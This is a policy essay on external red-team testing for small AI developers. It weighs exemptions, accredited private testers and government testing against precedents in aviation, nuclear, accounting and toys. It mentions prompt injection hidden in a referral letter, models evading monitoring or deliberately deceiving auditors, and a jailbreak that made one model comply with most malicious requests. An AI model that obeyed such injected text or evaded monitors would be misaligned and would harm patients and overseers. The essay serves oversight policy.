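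However, the records company creates some risks of its own. It connects the model to private data, feeds it documents from outside and sells it to clinicians who may trust its summaries. Its fine-tuning could also weaken the original safeguards. The original developer can't test for an instruction hidden in a referral letter, because it has never seen the product. A small company's ordinary failures will usually reach fewer people than a large one's, but size is a poor guide to catastrophic harm, because a single malicious user of a capable model could be enough to cause it.

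### What companies test when no law requires it

An exemption would do little harm if companies tested voluntarily whenever their models needed it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared how eight companies used outside testers. No law required the companies to use them, although those that had signed the EU's Code had promised to. None of the eight is a small developer, but some have far less money than others.

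| Company | Model | Outside testing found in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both before release |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including two government bodies |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside groups, not named |
| xAI | Grok-4 | Outside testers, not named |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state-linked academy |
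| Meta | Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

A developer's wealth doesn't explain this pattern well. Meta and Alibaba are among the richest companies in the world, and the Institute found no mention of outside testing for either company's model. Z.ai, which is much smaller, said it had given outside evaluators a version without the usual safeguards, set no limit on their queries and let them publish after release without its approval. By its own account, it gave testers more freedom in some respects than Google DeepMind, which capped their queries.

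The comparison relies heavily on what companies chose to disclose, including their answers to a survey, so a company marked "Not mentioned" may have tested without reporting it. Z.ai's tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to a government ministry and looked at "general safety issues", so the generous access doesn't show that the tests were demanding. Still, three of the eight companies had no outside testing on record, and all three had far more staff than the records company. Companies with fewer resources and less public attention probably wouldn't do much voluntary testing.

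### Triggering duties by measured capability

If neither size nor compute tracks risk well, a law could base the requirement on capability instead. Any developer, whatever its size, would have to bring in outside testers if its model could do certain dangerous things. Large companies' own safety frameworks already work roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons.

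But somebody has to test the model to find out whether the duty to test applies. In one method the Forum describes for assessing help with biological weapons, researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with access succeed. The records company would need volunteers, a safe simulation and a biologist to run such a trial. It could easily spend more on showing that it was exempt than on the red-team test.

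A capability trigger also rewards weak testing. A developer who gives the model poor tools or stops testing early will get a low score and avoid further duties, perhaps without intending to cheat. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, noted in a call for proposals that all capability-based governance relies on accurate evaluations, and warned that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

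A law could reduce the circularity by starting with a cheap screening test. The EU's Code does something similar with its exception for models that are as safe as a reference model. If a company adapts an open-weight model, someone may already have screened the original, since groups such as Epoch publish scores for the main ones. A regulator could base the trigger on that score and ask the small company only what it had changed. The company would still need a quick retest, because its own training might have added a dangerous ability or removed a safeguard.

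Anthropic's proposal leaves less of the measuring to the developer. Radar Digital reports that the proposal would measure a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems, and would give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. It is aimed at frontier laboratories, which can support such evaluators. A small developer would need a much lighter version, or someone else to pay for it.

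### Two exemptions in other fields

US law exempts small companies from outside checks in other fields. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires makers of children's products to have an accepted outside laboratory test them. After complaints from craft makers, Congress changed the law in 2011 to exempt "small batch" manufacturers from some of these tests. To qualify, a manufacturer must register each year and, in the previous year, must have earned no more than about $1 million from consumer products (a limit that rises with inflation) and made no more than 7,500 units of the product.

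Congress exempted these makers from certain outside tests but not from the safety standards. They must still certify that their products comply, but for many requirements they can rely on their own tests or other reasonable evidence. For some of the most serious hazards, including lead paint, small parts that a child could choke on, and unsafe cribs and pacifiers, even the smallest maker must have an outside laboratory test its products. A similar AI law might let small developers test for most harms themselves but require outsiders to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

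The effect of the small-batch exemption on children's safety is hard to measure. If one unit in 100,000 injures a child, a run of 7,500 units would cause 0.075 injuries on average, and doubling the risk would raise that to 0.15. Regulators would need to pool results from a great many makers to notice the difference. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a toy maker can check lead content against a fixed limit, while a developer has no comparable limit for jailbreaks.

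Researchers have studied the other exemption much more thoroughly. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million from 404(b), and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended the exemption to many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Exempt companies must still assess their own controls, much as a small AI developer might have to test its own model.

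*Internal Controls* (US Government Accountability Office, 2013) found that companies exempt from auditor attestation generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than companies that needed it. The exemption may not have caused the errors, because smaller companies tend to have fewer accountants anyway. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies close to the compliance threshold, which are more alike. It found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. This result covers all of section 404, so it includes the cost of the company's own assessment as well as the auditor's.

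*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the exemption's effects from 2007 to 2014. Exempt companies in the sample saved about $388 million in audit fees. But companies that failed to find and fix weak controls lost about $719 million in later earnings, and their failure to disclose those weaknesses delayed a fall of about $935 million in market value. Every exempt company saved on fees, but the losses were concentrated among those with hidden problems. This weighs against an AI exemption, because the developers who would benefit most from an outside test may be the ones who don't know they need it. An AI developer's failures can also hurt people who, unlike shareholders, never chose to take the risk.

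In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that companies near the exemption's size limit had an incentive to stay small, and that some invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just below a compute threshold or put a new model in a separate company with little revenue. Legislators could weaken that incentive by adding duties gradually as a company grows, which is close to what ACT requested in Europe.

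## The case for accredited private testers

An exemption lets small developers decide for themselves whether they need an outside test. Supporters of accredited private testers want more developers to buy one from a tester the government has vetted. In the basic version of the proposal, the government sets a safety standard and accredits testers, which means formally recognizing that they are competent and meet set rules. Each developer then hires an accredited tester. Supporters expect this demand to draw people and money into testing, and competition among testers to keep prices down and methods up to date.

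### How the proposals would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published their version in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry takes decisions about acceptable risk away from elected officials. They therefore propose that government choose the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Besides testing, these regulators could set requirements for their clients and collect fines.

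Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would first announce when it will license red-teaming companies and the date by which developers of frontier models must have a contract with one. An expert group would then decide which applicants qualify, based on whether their work justifies high confidence that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to get help with making toxins for an attack. The group would define "high confidence", re-examine licence holders frequently at first, and add more specific measures as it learned. A tester that did poor work to please its clients could lose its licence.

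Hadfield and Clark expect licensed regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them have to achieve the required outcome. That works only if government can measure the outcome. Government can count car accidents and see whether one regulator's clients have more of them. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the testers were any good.

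A licensing body could instead plant flaws in a model and ask applicants to find them. Suppose it planted ten and licensed testers who found at least eight. If each find is independent, a tester with a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw would pass about 93 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance would pass about 5 percent of the time. This would screen out weak testers fairly cheaply, but only for kinds of flaw the licensing body already knew how to plant.

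Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition needs enough clients to support several regulators, which is difficult if only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Requiring small developers to buy tests would enlarge the market, which gives supporters a reason to include them that is unrelated to the risk they pose. Small developers could also benefit if a private regulator held licences in several countries, because a start-up that sells abroad might satisfy several governments by hiring one tester.

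Government would still need money and experts to oversee the private regulators, although it might have to watch only five or ten of them instead of a thousand AI companies. Hadfield and Clark warn against neglecting this job, citing the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis.

Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, promotes a version that is voluntary for companies. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety outcomes and licensed "independent verification organizations" compete to check whether AI systems meet them. According to Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the verifiers would write the technical criteria. A company that passed would get a certificate it could use in court. Depending on the law, the certificate would either count as evidence in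 the company's favour or create a rebuttable presumption, which means the court would assume the company had complied unless the other side showed otherwise.

A voluntary scheme could still put pressure on the fifteen-person company that summarises patients' records to buy a test. If its larger rivals had certificates, a hospital might insist on one, and an injured patient might find the uncertified company easier to sue. Because companies could get the legal benefit only by paying for a test, the scheme would favour those that can afford one.

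Several states have taken up the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot program in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. Virginia ordered a study of the model in April, by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make verification compulsory only for "very large" frontier developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Small developers would not have to pay for an audit, and they might later be able to hire testers whose businesses had grown on large companies' fees.

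### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, describes how an accreditation system might be organised. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The audits cover a company's safety practices as well as its models, and red-teaming is one of their methods. The paper also gives rough price estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

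| Level | Length | What the auditors see | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs and safety documents, plus staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their full internal workings, and any company process | Several million dollars a year |
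| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware and tamper-evident records that could reveal deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but are likely to miss those that take skill to draw out. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

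*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Leading open-weight models are only months behind, so the level 1 recommendation might cover a start-up that sold a general assistant built on one. It probably wouldn't cover the records summariser, because that has a single purpose.

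The proposed accreditation programme would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, and organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The paper also suggests training academic researchers to increase the number of auditors.

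A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. To check an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and see whether the results agreed. This would catch careless work, though two auditors with the same training might miss the same flaw.

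The programme would be of limited help to the records company. None of the suggested endorsements covers medicine, where the company most needs an expert. The paper also calls for accredited organisations only from level 2 upwards. A single organisation or small team could do a level 1 audit if it disclosed its conflicts of interest. The companies least able to judge a tester would probably buy the cheapest audit, so a programme meant to help them would need to accredit level 1 testers too.

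### Germany's technical inspectors

Some advocates of outside testing cite Germany's TÜV, the technical inspection associations known mainly for checking cars. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces their origin to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have trusted outside assessors, accredited by recognised bodies, before it has a comparable disaster.

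Similar associations soon followed in other towns. According to the German broadcaster DW, they formed an umbrella organisation in 1873 and issued standards for building and maintaining boilers. After 1871, member companies could avoid government inspections, which gave factory owners a strong reason to join. Michael Adams, who studied the TÜV system at Hamburg University, told DW that the early associations were nonprofits and that the Prussian state paid their engineers well enough to work independently.

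The early TÜV was unlike the competitive market that Hadfield and Clark propose. The state paid the engineers, and the associations held monopolies until Germany opened the inspection market in the 1990s. This history shows that private inspectors can build expertise over many decades, but it is poor evidence that competition produces that expertise. Progress was also slow, since boiler explosions were still common in 1916.

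After the 1990s, the regional associations merged into large companies that compete for contracts worldwide. DW describes two cases in which their approval was worth little. TÜV Rheinland approved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had made them with counterfeit silicone. TÜV Süd certified an artificial hip. When a patient sought compensation for complications, TÜV Süd replied that its client had hired it only to check the paperwork against EU rules. Adams wants the state to check inspections at random and withdraw licences from inspectors who do bad work.

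The hip case matters for small developers because a certified tester can still sell a narrow test. A hospital shown a certificate for the records summariser would have to find out whether the tester had attacked the system or only read its documents. A regulator could make this easier by requiring certificates to state what the tester did.

### Hired engineers and in-house approval in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every aircraft design itself. Since the 1930s, the FAA and its predecessor have used designees, private people or organisations that a regulator authorises to grant certain approvals on its behalf.

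Some designees are individual engineers. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, they need an engineering degree or equivalent, as well as suitable knowledge and experience, and they determine whether engineering data complies with airworthiness standards. Some work only for their employer, while others are independent consultants. A small company that has designed a new aircraft seat can hire a consultant to check and approve its engineering data instead of waiting for an FAA engineer.

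JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???* reprints a 2025 commentary by Gary Leff, who writes that these consultants can do in weeks what might take the FAA months. Clients pay the consultants, many of whom are retired FAA engineers who know how the agency interprets its rules.

This arrangement would suit a small AI developer well. A regulator could authorise individual testers to examine, for example, whether hidden instructions can make a system reveal private data. The records company could then hire one for a few weeks, without employing its own specialist or contracting with a large firm. The tester would have some reason to resist pressure from a client, because losing the authorisation would mean losing all similar work. But AI testers still lack an agreed standard comparable to the published strength requirements for seats.

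The FAA also authorises whole organisations. Large manufacturers such as Boeing run in-house units whose employees approve much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Such a unit needs a procedures manual, training, records and an internal audit programme, which would be far too much for a company of fifteen people.

Boeing's unit came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that investigators found the FAA had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. They also found that managers often overruled technical experts to keep to the schedule. In internal surveys it cites, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29 percent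 feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Leff adds that Boeing communicated poorly with the FAA about MCAS, and that the agency's oversight was thin and deferential.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers. The FAA wrote several of the law's requirements into a revised order in October 2025. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the order prohibits interference with unit members. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* reports that the FAA now approves the choice of unit members and assigns them advisers at companies that hold its approval for an aircraft design. Unit members may also contact the FAA directly.

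The Boeing findings are mainly a warning against letting a developer's own red team approve its models on the government's behalf. They are weaker evidence against hiring outsiders, who have other clients and whose promotions don't depend on the company they are checking. But outsiders depend on their clients for fees and may also hesitate to deliver bad news.

The 2025 order could make independent consultants harder to find. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from a trade association for aviation businesses, says the order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees, because the FAA finds organisations more efficient to manage. Leff predicts that consultants will gradually disappear and start-ups will suffer. But the passage Leff quotes concerns only companies applying for an in-house unit, which are asked to make much less use of individual designees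 for the same work. A small manufacturer that never applies could still hire a consultant, provided enough of them stayed in business.

An AI regulator might also favor a handful of large testing firms, because they would be easier to supervise than hundreds of individuals. Small developers, however, would benefit from being able to hire individuals for short jobs.

### Aircraft makers that declare their own compliance

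Since 2004, the FAA has let makers of light-sport aircraft, which are small planes used mainly for recreation, declare that their aircraft meet consensus standards. Industry committees write these standards and the FAA accepts them. This cheaper option replaces the full design approval that the FAA requires for an airliner.

When the FAA later inspected a sample of these manufacturers, it found that most could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had declared. In 2012 it concluded that it should rely less on their declarations and take a larger part in certification. The missing evidence showed that a signed declaration was a poor guide to whether a company had done the work, though it didn't prove that the aircraft were unsafe.

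Even so, the FAA expanded the category in 2025. The rule replaced the weight limit, 1,320 pounds for most of these aircraft, with a limit on stall speed. It also allowed aeroplanes with up to four seats, and manufacturers can still declare their own compliance. When it proposed the change, the FAA pointed out that light-sport aircraft had a lower accident rate than amateur-built ones.

A similar rule for AI would let small developers test their own products against a published standard and sign a declaration, while a regulator or accredited tester inspected some of the products. That would cost much less than independently testing every product. But the FAA could draw on two decades of accident records, and people usually notice when an aircraft crashes. If the records summariser leaked a patient's file, the leak might go unnoticed, so a regulator would have to rely more on inspections than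 on reported accidents.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires outside audits but does not accredit the auditors. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote to get an independent bias audit every year. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that they must also publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

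The audit is much simpler than a red-team test. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The city's rules define who counts as independent and specify how to calculate the ratio, but do not set a minimum ratio. Because the task is so clear, private firms could start selling audits without any system of accreditation.

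For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law.

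The city's enforcement agency also had trouble telling. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

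Accrediting the auditors would have done little about employers who never hired one. A regulator of AI testing would also need to know which developers had to buy a test, perhaps through a register of products, and to check that they did. Otherwise a small developer that paid for a test would be at a disadvantage against rivals that ignored the rule.

### What a small developer would gain and still have to pay

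Accreditation would help a small developer most in choosing a tester. If an authority had examined each vendor's staff and checked some of its past work, the records company would not have to judge the vendors' methods and could choose among accredited vendors by specialty and price. It could also complain to the authority about a bad test. A hospital could give the test result more weight without hiring an expert to review it.

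The company would still have to pay the tester. If its fifteen employees cost an average of $150,000 a year each, its payroll would be $2.25 million. A level 1 audit at the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost between 13 and 27 percent of that. A narrow test of one medical product should cost less than an audit of a frontier system, but the company would have to pay again whenever it changed the product enough to need a new test.

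Accreditation could raise or lower the price of testing. Testers would have to pay for training and inspections, and would probably pass some of that cost on to clients. More competition could lower prices over time, although small developers would be bidding against much richer companies for the same specialists. Accreditation alone also leaves the developer to pay the whole fee, whereas in Prussia the state paid the boiler inspectors' salaries.

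## The case for government testing

Some tests need secret information or secure facilities that few private testers have, even accredited ones. Supporters of government testing want public bodies to run those tests. Most would leave routine tests to private firms, so they disagree with supporters of accreditation mainly about which tests are too sensitive for private firms to run.

### Who audits in other industries

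Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine existing audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They use "audit" broadly to cover red-teaming and other model evaluations as well as compliance checks. For each regime they recorded whether public or private bodies write the audit rules, collect the evidence and judge it.

They then rated each regime's "criticality", which combines four factors: how much a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how much effort it takes to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the auditors' information is. They had no direct measurements of these factors, so they used substitutes. For harm to outsiders, they looked up a relevant accident in the UK government's National Risk Register. For the effort of checking, they considered how invasive the tests are, from desk review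 to trials in real use.

They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. They assumed two companies with 25 percent each and four with 12.5 percent for advanced AI, which gives an index of 1,875. They treated anything above 1,000 as high.

The table averages the four criticality ratings, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

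| Audit regime | Criticality | Market concentration | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.5 | High | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.5 | High | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.25 | Low | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 1.75 | High | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.75 | High | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 2.0 | Medium | 6 |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.75 | Low | 7 |
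| Company accounts | 1.5 | Low | 8 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Medium | 9 |

Public bodies were most involved in the most critical industries. Their involvement tracked market concentration less closely. Many companies make medical software, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes part in every stage of auditing it. A government can evidently stay involved in a market full of small companies if it hires enough people. The researchers estimated that the FDA had about 1,200 staff evaluating medical devices.

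Stein and colleagues caution that they did not measure how effective any of these regimes was, or show that criticality causes governments to get involved. Their ranking of where governments do the auditing may also overstate the government's role in practice. Aircraft safety ranks second, although the FAA had let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself.

They derive a three-step rule for choosing an auditor from these cases. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if the auditor must see sensitive information, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The policymaker then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms are better suited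 when many audits are needed. Finally, the policymaker picks the type of auditor that fits those answers.

Applied to AI, the rule gives public bodies a direct role in testing for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially when testers need to see some or all of a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and audit AI developers' governance and most of their security.

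The paper covers general-purpose models rather than products built on them, so it doesn't say who should test the fifteen-person company's patient-records summariser. A test for instructions hidden in a referral letter needs only the system's inputs and outputs, and thousands of companies might need one, which suggests that private testers would be more efficient. But red-teaming has no agreed standard yet. On a strict reading of the first step, the company also shouldn't choose its own tester.

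### How many people a public tester would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They based this partly on existing regulators' ratios of audit staff to industry revenue, which they scaled to $25 billion, the estimated size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The FAA has roughly 1,820 auditing staff, or 29 per billion dollars of industry revenue, which scales to about 720 for AI. The FDA's ratio gives about 160.

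The researchers acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. If AI companies doubled their prices, the estimate would double even if the number of models to test stayed the same.

They also asked 11 specialists from AI laboratories, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one model. The resulting estimate was that a month of expert red-teaming would take 10 to 100 people if the risks turned out to be high. The estimate was the same for each of three other evaluations: drawing out hidden abilities, studying how people use the model, and assessing its effects on society.

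Together these come to between 40 and 400 person-months per model. A public body with 300 testers has 3,600 person-months a year, enough for 9 to 90 models. Automation has probably reduced the work since 2024, but a body of that size still couldn't give every small developer a full examination. It would have to choose the models that most needed testing, or offer small developers a much shorter examination.

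### Why some tests need secure facilities

Testing whether a model will help someone make weapons can itself be dangerous. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work, testers need to know the correct method. If they get the model to give correct instructions, the transcript may be a usable recipe. Stein and colleagues also warn that test material could leak into a model's training data, which would let the model score well by reproducing memorized answers. They recommend security clearances for testers who examine the internal workings of highly capable models.

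Nuclear weapons show why some of this work has to involve government. US law restricts most information about their design, even when a private person works it out independently. A start-up therefore can't simply hire a physicist to write realistic test questions. To find out whether its models revealed such information, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency tested a Claude model in a top-secret environment and later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could use outside that environment. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

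Tests of hacking ability need a different kind of containment, because the tester gives the model tools and a realistic network to attack and must keep it from reaching real machines. This is harder when the model is better at hacking. Biological trials in which novices do laboratory work need trained supervisors and a suitable laboratory, even when the organisms are harmless.

The records company has none of this. To test for these risks itself, it would need isolated computers, vetted staff and a plan for handling a leak, and it might use them for only a few days each year. A public laboratory can spread those costs over many models.

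A government laboratory could also save small developers work by testing each widely used open-weight model once and publishing a summary. If a company adapted one of these models, the laboratory could retest the adapted version with a fixed set of secret questions and return only a score. The developer would never see the questions, so nobody at the company would need a security clearance.

### Laboratory time for nuclear start-ups

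Small companies that design nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because they need equipment and radioactive materials that only government laboratories have. Since 2016, the US Department of Energy has offered them vouchers through a programme called the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear (GAIN). The department pays a national laboratory, and the company receives the laboratory's work instead of cash.

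According to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Opportunity* (2026), most vouchers are worth between $50,000 and $500,000, and the programme has about $4 million to $5 million a year. The company must contribute at least 20 percent of the project's full cost, but can do so in staff time. The low estimate for a level 1 audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* is $300,000. If the records company could get a test at that price on these terms, its minimum contribution would be $60,000, or less than 3 percent of a $2.25 million payroll.

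Some vouchers buy something close to an external test. GAIN describes a recent award to Tam Fortis, which is designing a reactor small enough for a helicopter to carry. Before the company settles on a design for its first physical test, it needs independent analysis to confirm, among other things, how temperature affects the reactor and how safely the reactor can shut down.

The programme is small. Its 2016 pilot awarded $2 million to eight of 29 applicants, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE nuclear innovation partnership gains steam*. GAIN lists at least 96 vouchers awarded between then and June 2025, including 16 in the 2024 financial year. Laboratories had completed at least 50 of these projects, and seven had been cancelled.

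Several start-ups have won repeat vouchers, including Kairos Power with at least seven and Oklo with at least five, which suggests that they found the laboratories' work useful. But a completed project doesn't show that a reactor became safer or reached the market sooner. Jordan and Link (2020) followed up companies from a separate clean-energy scheme after five years in *Evaluation of U.S. DOE Small Business Vouchers Pilot*. To learn whether nuclear vouchers work, researchers would have to compare the winners with similar companies that applied and lost.

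Large companies can win vouchers too. Westinghouse has received at least five, and the utility Constellation Energy won one in spring 2026 (Nuclear News, *GAIN vouchers go to Constellation, Nano Nuclear, and NuCube*, 2026). Small businesses get five extra points on an application otherwise scored out of 100. The bonus could decide a close contest, but it doesn't reserve any money for them.

The timetable would suit AI badly, because a developer could easily replace its model before the laboratory started testing it. Work should begin 19 weeks after a quarterly deadline, so a company that just missed one would wait about 32 weeks. The department intends companies to finish within a year of signing the agreement, but nine vouchers awarded before June 2023 were still marked as in progress on a list that runs to June 2025, though some of those entries may be out of date.

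The rules also bar companies from using vouchers for anything they could buy privately. GAIN's *Voucher Request Tips* explains that the law forbids national laboratories to compete with the private sector, and that the laboratories supply data rather than make design decisions. An AI scheme with the same rule might pay for a weapons test but not for an ordinary test of whether the records summariser leaks patients' data, which the company needs more. To help with both, a government would have to let developers spend some vouchers on accredited private testers.

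### Reactor test sites

A start-up that is ready to run a reactor also needs a safe place to run it. The Department of Energy has adapted the containment building of an old experimental reactor at Idaho National Laboratory for companies' microreactors. In 2025 the department conditionally chose Westinghouse and the start-up Radiant for the first tests. The companies pay for their own experiments but don't have to build a containment structure.

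The department also started a pilot programme in 2025 that lets it authorise test reactors outside the national laboratories. It aimed to have the first ones operating by July 4, 2026. In December 2025, Nuclear News reported that one participant, Deep Fission, was about to break ground. The programme offers companies a faster route to permission, but they must raise the money and build the reactors themselves.

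The Idaho site is the more useful example for AI. A government could maintain a secure computing cluster where a small developer uploads its model and government testers attack it. The developer would need to trust the government with the model's parameters, which may be the developer's most valuable property. A company that builds on an open-weight model has less to lose, because anyone can already download most of what it would upload.

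### Reduced fees at the nuclear regulator

The government could charge developers for testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies for the hours its staff spend reviewing their applications, and collects annual fees from licence holders. By law it must recover nearly all its budget through these fees, apart from activities that Congress has excluded.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate at $337 an hour. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for qualifying work, because Congress removed overheads and support staff from their rate. Four AI testers working four 40-hour weeks would cost about $216,000 at the standard rate and $99,000 at the lower one. The lower rate depends on the kind of reactor, so large companies can get it too.

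The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges small entities reduced annual fees for licences to use radioactive materials. A company that uses radiation to inspect welds, for example, would pay $34,300 a year without the reduction. The commission expects to forgo $10.4 million through these reductions in 2026, about 1 percent of its $971.5 million budget. A regulator with many large clients can evidently afford to charge small ones much less, and an AI regulator could do the same if the largest developers paid most of its costs.

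In August 2026 the NRC also introduced caps on what it charges for reviews that end in a formal safety evaluation. If a review runs over the cap through no fault of the applicant, neither the applicant nor other licence holders pay the excess. A cap would help small AI developers, who have little idea in advance how long a red-team test will take. But it would also give the regulator a reason to stop early, and a shorter test is more likely to miss rare failures.

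### What government AI testers do now

Among public bodies that test AI models and publish their budgets, the UK AI Security Institute is the best funded. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 leading models, some before release. Companies take part voluntarily.

The Institute also gives away Inspect, its 2024 software framework for evaluating models. A user supplies a set of tasks, a method for presenting them to the model and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test and keeps a record. If the model uses tools, Inspect can confine it to an isolated environment. An engineer at the records company could use it to repeat an outside tester's attacks after every update, though someone would still have to write the tasks and check the difficult answers.

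The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, enough to employ about 50 people at $200,000 each with nothing left for computing.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's help. With a common jailbreak, one of the models complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent. This is a practical way to test open-weight models because it takes no engineering time from the developer, and it benefits everyone who builds on them.

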